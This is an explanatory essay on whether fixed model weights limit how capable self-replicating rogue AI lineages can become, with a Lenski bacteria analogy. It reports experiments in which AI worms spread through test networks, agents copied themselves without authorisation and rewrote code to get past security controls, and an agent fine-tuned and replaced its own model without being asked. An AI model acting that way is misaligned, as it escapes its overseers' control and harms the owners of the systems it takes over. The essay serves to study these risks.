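# Do fixed model weights limit how capable a rogue AI lineage can become?

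## Rogue AI lineages and the parts of them that can change

A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI agents that copy themselves outside human control and pass changes on to their copies. Researchers worry about such lineages because self-copying programs are hard to shut down, and because copies that differ from one another can evolve. How capable a lineage could become depends partly on which of its parts can change from one copy to the next. In many cases researchers describe, the agents can rewrite their own instructions and code, but the underlying AI model stays the same.

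### What an agent has to copy

The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers set these numbers by training the model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, even after the model has answered a million questions.

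A model by itself turns text into more text. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory files and control code. The control code runs in a loop. It sends the model a prompt with the agent's instructions and a record of events so far. The model returns text, which the control code reads as an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The control code then carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next round.

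To reproduce, an agent has to get both the scaffold and a model working somewhere else. It always has to copy at least some of the scaffold. Whether it also has to copy the weights, which are far larger, depends on where the model runs.

eggsyntax (2026), in *Personality Self-Replicators*, describes agents that leave the model where it is. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that attracted intense interest early in 2026. Anyone can download the framework, so all that is peculiar to one agent is a few text files holding its personality and instructions, about 50 KB in total. For its reasoning the agent calls a model over the internet, typically a commercial one. Making a copy then takes a handful of routine steps: set up a server, install the framework, upload the text files and start the new instance. eggsyntax regards the technical side as trivial for current models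 and money as the harder part, since an agent without an owner must eventually pay its own way. Such an agent also depends on a company that can refuse to serve it.

An agent that carries its own weights avoids that dependence but has far more data to copy. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 1 TB, which is 20 million times the size of the text files. A slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second can send the 50 KB of text files almost at once, but needs a little over nine days to send 1 TB. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 GB at the same precision and would upload in about four hours. The receiving machine must also have enough memory and processing power to run the model.

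Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a self-copying agent could download its weights again from a public site. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, the parent only needs to pass on the scaffold and the model's name. Copies can also share a model, with those on weak machines sending their queries to copies on stronger ones.

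### Three kinds of heritable change

A lineage is an agent and its successive copies, with the changes they inherit. Selection acts on inherited differences, and exact copies have none. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a language model that reproduces by copying its weight file cannot evolve. This is correct for the model alone, but an agent with fixed weights also has a scaffold, which can differ between copies.

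Scaffold edits are the easiest heritable change to make. An agent may add a line to its instructions, write itself a new tool or keep a note about a mistake, and any copy that receives the edited files inherits the difference. Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, gives examples of how an agent can improve without a new model, such as learning to find useful information, choose the right tool or check that it has finished a task. According to eggsyntax, agents like OpenClaw can mutate quite freely and still function, because the files that define them are ordinary prose. Computer code breaks more easily. Hintze built a tiny language model that reproduces by writing out the program that trains its successor, and sampled 60 offspring over three generations. Of these, 43 were exact copies, and each of the other 17 carried an error that stopped it from reproducing. Those errors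 were random, though, whereas an agent that edits its own code can run the result before passing it on.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights. To do it, an agent needs access to the weights, training software and enough computing power. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent was given a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train anything, the agent fine-tuned and replaced the open-weight model that ran both the application it was maintaining and future instances of itself. Those instances would start from the altered weights, so the change counts as heritable.

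A lineage can also switch to another model. An agent that calls its model over the internet may need only a changed setting and an account with a different provider. A switch can also happen during copying, as it did in some of the tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). In those tests, agents running on the commercial models Claude and GPT had to install a working model and its scaffold on another machine. They copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model available on the host, so the replica ran on a different model from its parent.

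A fixed-weight lineage can change its scaffold but not its model's weights. A weight-changing lineage can fine-tune its model or replace it with another. A copy belongs to a lineage by descent, whatever parts of it have changed, so membership doesn't depend on whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent. Gorbachev (2026), in *Compound Agents Agenda*, finds it far from clear what an agent's "self" consists of, even though most of its capabilities lie in the weights.

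### Fitness and capability

Fitness is how fast a variant spreads relative to others in a given environment. Capability is what an agent can do, measured by its success on tasks of stated difficulty at a stated cost. The two often go together, since an agent that plans better may find more machines to run on. But eggsyntax lists other reasons one agent might spread more than another, including a stronger tendency to copy itself and skill at acquiring resources.

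Suppose two agents run on the same weights with the same tools, and one of them acquires an instruction to copy itself every hour instead of every day. Both can still solve the same problems, but the faster copier's descendants will soon outnumber the other's many times over, as long as there are free machines to fill. If the slower agent then improves its debugging tools and completes harder programming tasks, its capability rises, but its fitness rises only if the extra skill brings in machines or money.

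Hintze's experiments show the same separation in actual replicators, though very small ones, with at most about 1.2 million parameters. In one experiment Hintze followed a single lineage and at each step kept the fitter of two offspring, with fitness given by

F = A² / C

where A is the fraction of an organism's test offspring that can themselves reproduce and C is the average computing cost of making a copy. Selection cut that cost from 60 trillion arithmetic operations to 2.6 billion, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. On the way the lineage lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to one another. It could copy itself perfectly well without one. A side task on a list of 32 random words never improved. A second lineage, under the same selection, began with 100 correct answers to 100 factual questions and after 300 steps could answer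 84. Nothing in the selection rewarded knowing the answers, so errors in them accumulated.

Copying speed is also an incomplete measure of fitness, because the copies may not work. In another of Hintze's populations, selection favoured whichever organism copied itself using the fewest resources, whether or not the copies worked. A mutant that had almost stopped training its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Hintze therefore counts only viable offspring when measuring fitness.

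Evidence that a rogue lineage is spreading is therefore weak evidence that it is becoming more capable. eggsyntax expects selection to make such agents better at surviving and spreading, but only within the limits of the underlying model.

### How real such lineages are

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an influential version of the idea, which it called the rogue replication threat model. In this scenario, future AI agents outside anyone's control might earn or steal money, use it to obtain computing power, run more copies of themselves and hide from people trying to shut them down. A large enough population could then do serious damage.

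By 2026 researchers had tested much of the copying. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) that used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network, where it ran for seven days without human help. Over 15 such runs, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines on average and started working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies, and the mean was 5.1. The spread slowed towards the end because the worm was running out of machines and the remaining ones were harder to enter, so the slowdown doesn't show whether the agents themselves had stopped improving.

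The test favoured the worm because every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran active defences. To save hardware, the researchers also served the model from a shared pool of GPUs during the main runs, so those runs did not test whether a copy could set up its own model. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, and the worm completed it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

It was more limited as an experiment on evolution, which the researchers did not set out to study. They did not fine-tune the model or instruct the worm to improve its code or weights. New copies received some information from their parents, such as which machines remained as targets, but the design had no mechanism for passing improvements down the generations. The agents did sometimes rewrite their own code to get around local security controls. The main results are counts of the machines the worm reached,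 with no comparison of skill between earlier and later generations.

The worm could use information its model had not learned in training, even though the model's weights were fixed. Guan and colleagues added three machines with security flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and supplied public information about those flaws while the worm was running. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines.

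The hardware requirement may be falling. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, tested small models on the kind of cheap processors found in smart ovens and television boxes, and a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 hardware types. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that the resulting replicators might take days to double in number. However, their tests were simplified. They left out some security steps, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

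Researchers debated in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 whether any of this is close to Darwinian evolution. In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that "evolvable AI" might soon emerge. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), they mainly argue that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of such systems will select for the ones that escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They want reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a commentary that they had overstated how near the danger is. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), argues that present systems resemble farm animals more than wild ones, since people choose which variants to keep. Even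 the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code, ranks them on coding tests that humans picked. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry pointed to experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation. They granted that this was not yet a product of evolution, but argued that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible and that regulators should not wait for more certainty. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry was not persuaded by the appeal to precaution, but he endorsed their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

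## The argument that fixed weights set a ceiling

A lineage that cannot change its weights seems bound to run out of improvements, because the same model does the reasoning in every generation. eggsyntax relies on this idea in *Personality Self-Replicators*, expecting selection to improve self-copying agents only "within boundaries set by the capability levels of the underlying model or models". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

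1. Only the scaffold varies. Every copy runs on the same weights.
2. For given weights, there is some finite capability that no scaffold within reach can exceed.
3. Selection moves the lineage towards that capability, with gains that shrink along the way.
4. Well-built scaffolds are already close to it.

If this argument is right, a rogue lineage cannot become much more capable than the same model already is for ordinary users. An evaluator could then estimate how capable a fixed-weight lineage might become by testing the model in a good scaffold and adding a small margin.

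Premise 1 restricts the argument to lineages with fixed weights, so it does not cover agents that can switch to another model. According to eggsyntax, such switching is one reason model providers would struggle to shut these agents down.

Premise 3 is not needed for the conclusion. If a lineage cannot exceed some limit and users are already near that limit, the lineage cannot get far above the users, whatever selection does. Premise 3 adds the prediction that improvement will slow down and level off. If selection pushed a lineage in some other direction, that prediction would be false, but the lineage would not become any more capable.

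### Ceilings, plateaus and diminishing returns

The ceiling is the highest capability that any scaffold within reach could get from a given set of weights. A plateau is a period in which measured gains have stopped or nearly stopped. Diminishing returns means each round of change adds less than the one before. All three can look the same on a graph of early results.

A lineage can plateau well below its ceiling. Suppose its agents pass about half of a set of programming tasks for twenty generations in a row because they cannot tell which of their repairs worked. One new testing tool might then take them to 60%.

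Returns can also diminish forever without reaching a ceiling. If successive rounds of change lengthen the tasks an agent can finish by 1 hour, then 1/2 an hour, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the total gain passes 2 hours after 4 rounds, 4 hours after 31 rounds and 10 hours after 12,367 rounds, and eventually passes any number. If the gains instead halve each time, from 1 hour to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they never add up to more than 2 hours. The two totals are identical after two rounds and differ by five minutes after three.

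A population can also stop improving on a fitness peak, a type that every available small change would make less fit. A much better type may exist, but the population would have to pass through worse ones to get there. Agents may escape such peaks more easily than organisms do. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such agents could choose their own changes and make large ones, whereas genetic mutations are small and random.

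### The frozen-weight theorem

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give the ceiling argument a mathematical form. They consider an agent that revises its work in rounds. Let V be the quality of the work, V₀ its starting value, and B a number that V cannot exceed. If round t adds at least ηₜ on average, and every ηₜ is positive, then after T rounds

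V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B

and therefore

η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ B − V₀.

This holds however large T becomes. Infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so the gains must too.

For example, if an agent starts at 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.70, and each round closes a third of the remaining gap, its score after t rounds is 0.70 − 0.30 × (2/3)ᵗ.

| Round | Gain | Score after the round |
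|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.695 |

The gains add up to 0.30 if the rounds go on for ever, and the first three rounds supply 70% of that.

The smooth curve comes from assuming that each round closes a third of the gap. The theorem limits only the total gain. An agent with the same starting point and ceiling could gain 0.002 a round for fifty rounds and then 0.15 in a single round. So a long run of small gains does not show that the agent has no room left to improve, and the theorem does not strictly imply diminishing returns in the sense that every round adds less than the one before. But the agent cannot make large gains indefinitely. With 0.30 of room, at most 30 rounds can add 0.01 or more.

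Conversely, if every round adds at least some fixed amount, however small, V eventually passes any bound, so there is no ceiling. Gains that shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 fall between the two results, because they approach zero but their sum grows without limit.

To apply this to agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a self-improving system as a pair (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the scaffold, which the agent can rewrite. They then make two assumptions.

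The first is that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes the agent can make. In their example, an agent is stuck on a test that passes and fails at random. It writes a small script that isolates the test, and keeps the script for later rounds. The agent can now check repairs that it couldn't check before, although its weights haven't changed.

The second assumption is that the weights still set an upper limit, V*(W), on the quality that any scaffold the model can build will reach. On this view, the agent is like a craftsman with fixed hands and a changeable workshop. Better tools let the craftsman do more, but no change to the workshop makes the hands more skilful.

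Replacing B with V*(W) gives the frozen-weight ceiling. Rewriting the scaffold can add at most V*(W) − V₀ in total, and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise V*(W).

The first assumption makes the path to that ceiling unpredictable. An agent whose present tools allow a score of at most 0.50 may stay at 0.49 for a long time, then write a tool that raises the limit to 0.62 and start improving again. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore conclude that freezing the weights guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour below it. They direct this conclusion at the safety frameworks of AI companies. The companies already test models in good scaffolds but mostly schedule new tests around training events, so a scaffold that an agent rewrites between two tests can go unexamined.

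Nobody has measured whether real agents satisfy either assumption, as the three researchers acknowledge. They checked the algebra in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, but Lean cannot verify claims about how agents behave. The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, that the weights impose a bound. Once that is granted, the proof takes two lines, so the main dispute is whether to grant it.

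### Adding more agents

A rogue lineage would be a population, so several of its members could work on the same problem and keep the best answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that this does not raise the bound. With any number of agents, the best value the group can attain equals the best its strongest member can attain, because selection only chooses among answers the agents can already produce. If one agent's best possible answer is worth 0.6 and another's is worth 0.7, picking the better of the two yields at most 0.7.

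They had expected a group to do strictly better in some cases, but trying to prove it in Lean produced a counterexample in which two agents can each reach only one answer, and the two answers are different but equally good. Extra agents do help with speed. A group that keeps the best output in every round can improve as fast as whichever member is improving fastest at the time, so it reaches the ceiling sooner.

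This result concerns the best value attainable, not the share of tasks solved. Suppose two agents with different tools face ten tasks, and one can solve the first five and the other the last five. If a solved task is worth 1, each agent's best attainable value is 1, and so is the pair's, as the theorem requires. But if the pair has a verifier, a test that can tell whether an attempt succeeded, it is twice as capable as either agent when measured by the share of tasks solved, because it can solve all ten and each agent alone solves only five.

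The weights can still bound what the pair does, because V*(W) covers every scaffold the model can construct, including one that coordinates many agents. But finding the limit of a single agent doesn't tell an evaluator the limit of the lineage. The commenter who wrote about large mutations similarly expects groups of self-copying agents to do things that nobody would predict from studying one of them.

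Without a verifier, the group may have to vote. A majority vote gets a task right only if fewer than half of the voters fail on it. Copies that share weights are poor voters because they tend to fail on the same problems, as 30 agents from one model family did in the paper's coding tests.

### Whether the weights impose a finite limit

Premise 2 has theoretical support for the simplest part of a scaffold, the prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses the text in its context to infer which one it has been given. Because a prompt only supplies evidence about the task, it can narrow the range but cannot add a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the range.

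They demonstrated this with small neural networks trained to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from one coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A suitable prompt could make a network predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, although in practice only "soft" prompts, made of numbers that don't correspond to actual flips, fully achieved this.

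The next target was a coin that has a 20% bias in half of the sequences and an 80% bias in the other half. No prompt could make the network optimal for this target, but further training of its weights could. A run of example flips pushes the network's estimate towards a single value. Mostly tails moves it towards 20% and mostly heads towards 80%, but an even mixture moves it towards 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of sequence. The network cannot represent "either 20% or 80%, and nothing in between" unless its weights change.

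It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new to a model with such broad training. Other theoretical work also suggests that prompting has limits. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, can take in only a limited amount of new information through prompt tuning, however long the prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) derives limits for ordinary text prompts and offers an explanation of why short prompts fail on long tasks.

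But besides supplying a prompt, a scaffold can keep files outside the model and fetch them when useful, run programs, and call the model thousands of times with a different prompt each time. A limit on what one prompt can convey therefore does not limit what the whole agent can do.

Lu (2026) proves in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent with a fixed set of outside resources can only ever solve problems that are computable from those resources, no matter how often it revises itself. Lu analyses the whole agent and includes agents that rewrite the procedure by which they improve. The proof uses computability theory, which studies what programs can solve in principle, with no limit on time or memory.

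This ceiling is far too high to be of practical use. Even with no special resources, the class contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer program could settle. Lu says the result puts no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that has a slow method for answering an endless family of questions and saves each answer in a table. The table can grow without limit, so the agent can answer more and more questions quickly while staying in the class it started in.

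Lu's result shows why premise 2 has to say "within reach", and why a measure of capability has to account for the resources used. If every possible scaffold counted, one could give the agent a finished program for each task, and the weights would hardly matter. The only scaffolds that count are those a lineage could find or build, and then run, with its own model and the time and money it has.

Defined this way, the ceiling depends on the lineage's circumstances as well as its weights. It can rise when the agents get more computing time, or when somebody publishes a good tool they can download. The final bound in the frozen-weight theorem applies to scaffolds "the model can construct", which seems to exclude downloaded tools.

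The limit of a fixed set of weights evidently depends even on how much the model reasons. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a framework in which a model with frozen weights rewrites its own scaffold. To hold the model's capability per step constant, the researchers switched off its extended reasoning while it worked on tasks, and switched it on while it rewrote the scaffold.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that their bound does not apply to a scaffold with permission to fine-tune the model, because W is then no longer fixed.

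### What selection does to a population

The frozen-weight theorem assumes that each round improves on the last. Evolution does not guarantee this, so premise 3 needs a separate argument. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) contains a theorem that could support it.

In the model, each AI program designs its successors. The possible programs form an infinite tree, in which every program branches into those it might produce and no line returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the computing power that humans allot to its descendants. Fitter programs therefore have more descendants, but the traits of those descendants depend on the program that designs them.

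Fitness need not increase in this model. In Harris's simplest example, each program in a single line designs a worse successor, and fitness falls towards zero. Even when there are several types, selection may not favour the fittest, because how reliably a type passes on its advantages also matters. Suppose one scaffold yields 2 offspring per generation but is so fragile that only 40% of them work, while another yields 1.5, of which 90% work. The first leaves 0.8 working offspring on average and dies out, while the second leaves 1.35 and spreads. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", and Harris reports that experiments on viruses have confirmed it.

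If every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, for instance by proposing an exact copy, long-run growth cannot fall below a certain level. Average fitness can still swing up and down forever, because an exact copy can design bad offspring just as its parent could, and the next generation can lose whatever the copy preserved.

Harris therefore uses a stronger condition. Every program must have at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever clones itself. If reachable fitness also has a finite upper limit, the average fitness of the population converges to that limit, and the share of programs with fitness close to it approaches 100%.

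The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2, at least 10% of offspring are locked copies, and some locked line has a fitness of 1.95. Call the locked programs with fitness above 1.9 the fit group. Outside this group, programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked programs above 1.9 may multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the fit group, so they add at most 1.8 offspring each to the population outside it. That population therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation, while the locked line grows by 1.95. The ratio of the locked line to the population outside the fit group rises by at least 2.6% per generation, or about 13-fold over 100 generations. Repeating the comparison with thresholds closer and closer to 2 proves the theorem.

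A rogue lineage would differ from this model in several ways. Nobody would allot it computing power, so its fitness would depend on the machines its agents could rent or break into and on how defenders responded. The programs in the model do not communicate, merge their code or adapt their designs to what other programs do, whereas rogue agents could share useful files. Locked copies also fit poorly with a lineage whose members can rewrite themselves, since somebody would have to build descendants that never change. The theorem also gives no general rate of convergence, which could take longer than the lineage survives.

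The larger difficulty is that the theorem is about fitness, not capability. Harris gives the example of people rewarding programs both for being useful and for seeming useful. If programs can reach the highest values of both together, the population ends up maximally useful and maximally deceptive. A rogue lineage would likewise improve at whatever helped it spread. This could make it less capable, as happened with Hintze's tiny replicators, which came to need far fewer resources per copy but lost abilities that selection did not reward.

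Premise 3 is therefore plausible only where spreading depends on solving harder problems. It also claims that gains shrink along the way. Support for this claim comes more from experiments than from theorems, especially experiments in which biologists kept bacteria in constant conditions for thousands of generations.

### A ceiling of unknown height

The frozen-weight theorem requires a measure of quality that has a maximum. The usual measures have one by construction, since an agent can't, for example, pass more than 100% of a set of tests. The ceiling therefore comes from the score, and gains in that score must shrink for any agent, including one that replaces its model every week. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare this to an exam marked out of a hundred, where a student can never gain more marks than are still missing.

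Shrinking gains in such a score can hide large gains in capability. Suppose an agent's success rate on single steps rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. The first gain is 0.09 and the second only 0.009. If a job takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent, the agent completes it about once in 38,000 attempts at 0.90 per step. At 0.99 it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.999, 90% of the time.

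Some measures of capability, such as the length of task an agent can finish or the money it can earn, have no built-in maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect progress on such measures to level off, because an agent will overfit to a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors get harder to correct, and the agent may start gaming the measure. They have not proved any of this, and they concede that gaming is a fault in the measurement and not a limit on capability.

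Even if given weights have a true ceiling, we can't tell how much it limits a rogue lineage without knowing roughly how high it is. If ordinary users get a score of 0.60 from a model and its ceiling is 0.63, a rogue lineage has almost nothing to gain from better scaffolds. If the ceiling is 0.95, the lineage could become far more capable than anything those users have seen. The theorem is true in both cases, so the argument's practical importance depends on premise 4, that well-built scaffolds are already close to the ceiling.

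There is a reasonable case that fixed weights limit how capable a rogue lineage can become. Companies and researchers worldwide are trying to improve scaffolds, with more money and people than a young lineage would have, and many publish what they find. To outperform other users of the same model, a lineage would have to discover an improvement that all these developers had missed, or at least one that ordinary users had not yet adopted. Many users lag behind the best available scaffolds, so the conclusion is safer if the lineage is compared with skilled users.

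But premise 4 is easier to refute than to confirm. Each new scaffold that beats the previous best shows that the previous best was not close to the ceiling, while failing to find a better one may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place. As Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out, OpenAI's safety framework treats any one-time test of a model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what it may later do. Recent results support that caution. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) cites a system that raised one fixed model's score on held-out tasks from 40.5% to 61.9% by changing only its scaffold.

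Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to show how much scaffolds can add. It would hold a model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn. The first has no tools, the second lets the agent run tests, the third adds code search, and the fourth lets the agent write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, the experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

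If that share stays the same across all four scaffolds, scaffold changes do not expand what the agent can do. If the share rises with each new scaffold, the changes do expand it, and under the fourth the share might keep rising during a single run. Neither result would show how high the ceiling is, because success within a limited number of attempts gives only a lower bound on what the weights allow.

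## Slowing adaptation in bacteria and the constant-environment premise

Many biologists have assumed that a population in an unchanging environment must eventually run out of ways to improve. The ceiling argument's third premise is a similar claim about AI agents, that a lineage's gains shrink as selection goes on. An unusually long experiment has tested the biological claim. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which evolved under the same conditions for tens of thousands of generations.

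### Twelve populations in the same medium

Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes the daily routine. The bacteria live in a simple liquid medium in which glucose is the scarce resource. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the cells multiply about 100-fold, use up the glucose and remain until the next transfer. That is between six and seven doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so new mutations supply all the variation.

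The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. Frozen cells stay alive, so later bacteria can compete against their ancestors. To run a competition, the researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two grow together in the usual medium, and count both at the start and the end. Relative fitness, w, is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. A w of 1.26 means the evolved bacteria double 12.6 times while the reference strain doubles 10 times.

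### Two curves for the same data

After 50,000 generations a typical population had a fitness of about 1.7 relative to the ancestor. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to these data in 2013. With t as the number of generations, the first is a hyperbola:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

As t grows, the fraction t / (t + 4431) gets closer and closer to 1, so w approaches 1.7007 and never exceeds it. The second curve is a power law:

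w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

It rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

The power law puts fitness after t generations at (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950 times its starting level. By this formula, fitness rises 26% over the first 2,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000 it rises only 3.9%, from 1.660 to 1.725 times the starting level, so a period ten times as long brings less than a sixth of the improvement.

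| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.218 | 1.259 |
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 20,000 | 1.574 | 1.555 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

The two curves stay within about 0.04 of each other between generations 2,000 and 40,000, although only one of them has a limit. They separate clearly only later.

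Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, followed nine of the populations to generation 60,000, 10,000 generations past the data used for the two curves. They left out three populations that the standard competition can't measure. One had begun to feed on another ingredient of the medium, and two no longer formed colonies that researchers could count reliably. Because the expected differences were small, the team ran more than 1,100 competitions.

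All nine populations gained fitness. From generation 40,000 to 60,000 the average gain was 5.1%, compared with the 1.3% predicted by the hyperbola and the 3.9% predicted by the power law. The hyperbola's forecast was clearly too low, and the power law's was a little low, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance. The gains did not visibly shrink within this interval. They averaged 2.4% in the first half and 2.7% in the second, a difference well within the noise.

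The experiment therefore shows diminishing returns throughout, but no detectable upper limit. This doesn't prove there is no limit, since a curve with a much higher limit might also fit the data. But physical constraints don't obviously impose a limit soon. Lenski and colleagues point out that the power law, even millions of generations ahead, predicts growth rates that some species of bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

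Improvement without a limit can still be too slow to produce large gains. Under the power law, fitness reaches twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. It doubles again around generation 420 million, about 170,000 years later. A lineage of agents that followed the same curve and completed a round of changes every minute would still need about 800 years to reach the second doubling. There is no reason to expect agents to follow this exact curve.

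The experiment also shows that early data can easily suggest a ceiling that isn't there. When Wiser's team fitted the curves to only the first part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola, which levels off, consistently underestimated later improvement, while the power law predicted it well. Fitting a levelling curve to a few dozen rounds of an agent's progress could lead to the same mistake.

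One population, known as Ara+1, did come close to a plateau. Each of the three times Lenski and colleagues measured its fitness, it was at least 4% below that of any other population. It should have had the most room to improve, yet it gained only 2.5% over the 20,000 generations, the least of the nine. The researchers infer that its earlier mutations had left it with fewer ways to improve. They suspect, but have not shown, that the cause was a mobile piece of DNA that had inserted itself into many genes and disrupted them. The other populations had the same ancestor and the same medium, so the limit on Ara+1 came from its history. A rogue lineage that stalls may likewise be limited by its own earlier changes, so its stalling would be weak evidence about what another lineage could achieve with the same weights.

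### Whether the measure of fitness matters

The relative fitness in these experiments compares two strains' growth per generation. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, examined whether the results change if one compares growth over a whole daily cycle instead. If the evolved bacteria double E times in a cycle and the ancestor doubles A times, the advantage is E/A − 1 per generation and proportional to E − A per cycle.

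The choice between fitness per cycle and fitness per generation can decide whether a population appears to have stopped improving. Suppose the evolved bacteria always manage two more doublings per cycle than the ancestor, but use the shared glucose less and less efficiently. The ancestor then completes 6 doublings in an early competition, 5 in a later one and 4 in the last. The advantage per cycle stays at 2 doublings, while the advantage per generation rises from 0.33 to 0.40 and then to 0.50. In a simulation in which the bacteria's yield slowly fell, Fink and Manhart found that fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising.

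In the real competition data, both measures give the same long-term trend, so Lenski's main result holds under either. But they rank the twelve populations differently at almost every time point, and each gives a different population as the fittest overall. Fink and Manhart recommend the per-cycle measure because a cycle is a fixed period of time that does not depend on which strains are competing.

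Measures of agents' progress can disagree in a similar way. A lineage's success rate on a set of tasks might stay at 60% for many rounds while the cost of each success fell by half. It would then have reached a plateau in successes per attempt but not in successes per dollar.

### Why the gains shrink

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also built a mathematical model that produces a power law from two known features of the experiment, diminishing-returns epistasis and clonal interference.

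Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations an organism has. With diminishing returns, a beneficial mutation helps a well-adapted organism less than a poorly adapted one. A mutation that would make the ancestor 10% fitter might make a descendant that has already improved in other ways only 3% fitter. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) reports that biologists have seen this pattern in many species and conditions, and also finds it in a species of yeast. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* offers one theoretical explanation, which is that a well-adapted organism has more that can go wrong. As adaptation proceeds, more of the possible mutations are harmful and the helpful ones bring less benefit, which leads to a power law.

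Clonal interference occurs when members of a population acquire different beneficial mutations at the same time. Because these bacteria cannot exchange genes, the improved lines compete until one displaces the others, whose mutations are lost. How this affects the shape of the fitness curve is less clear. In the simulations in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, stronger epistasis (interaction between mutations) slowed the growth of fitness however many strains were competing. More clonal interference made the curve rise faster when mutations did not interact, and made no difference when they interacted strongly. Epistasis is therefore the better-supported explanation for the slowing.

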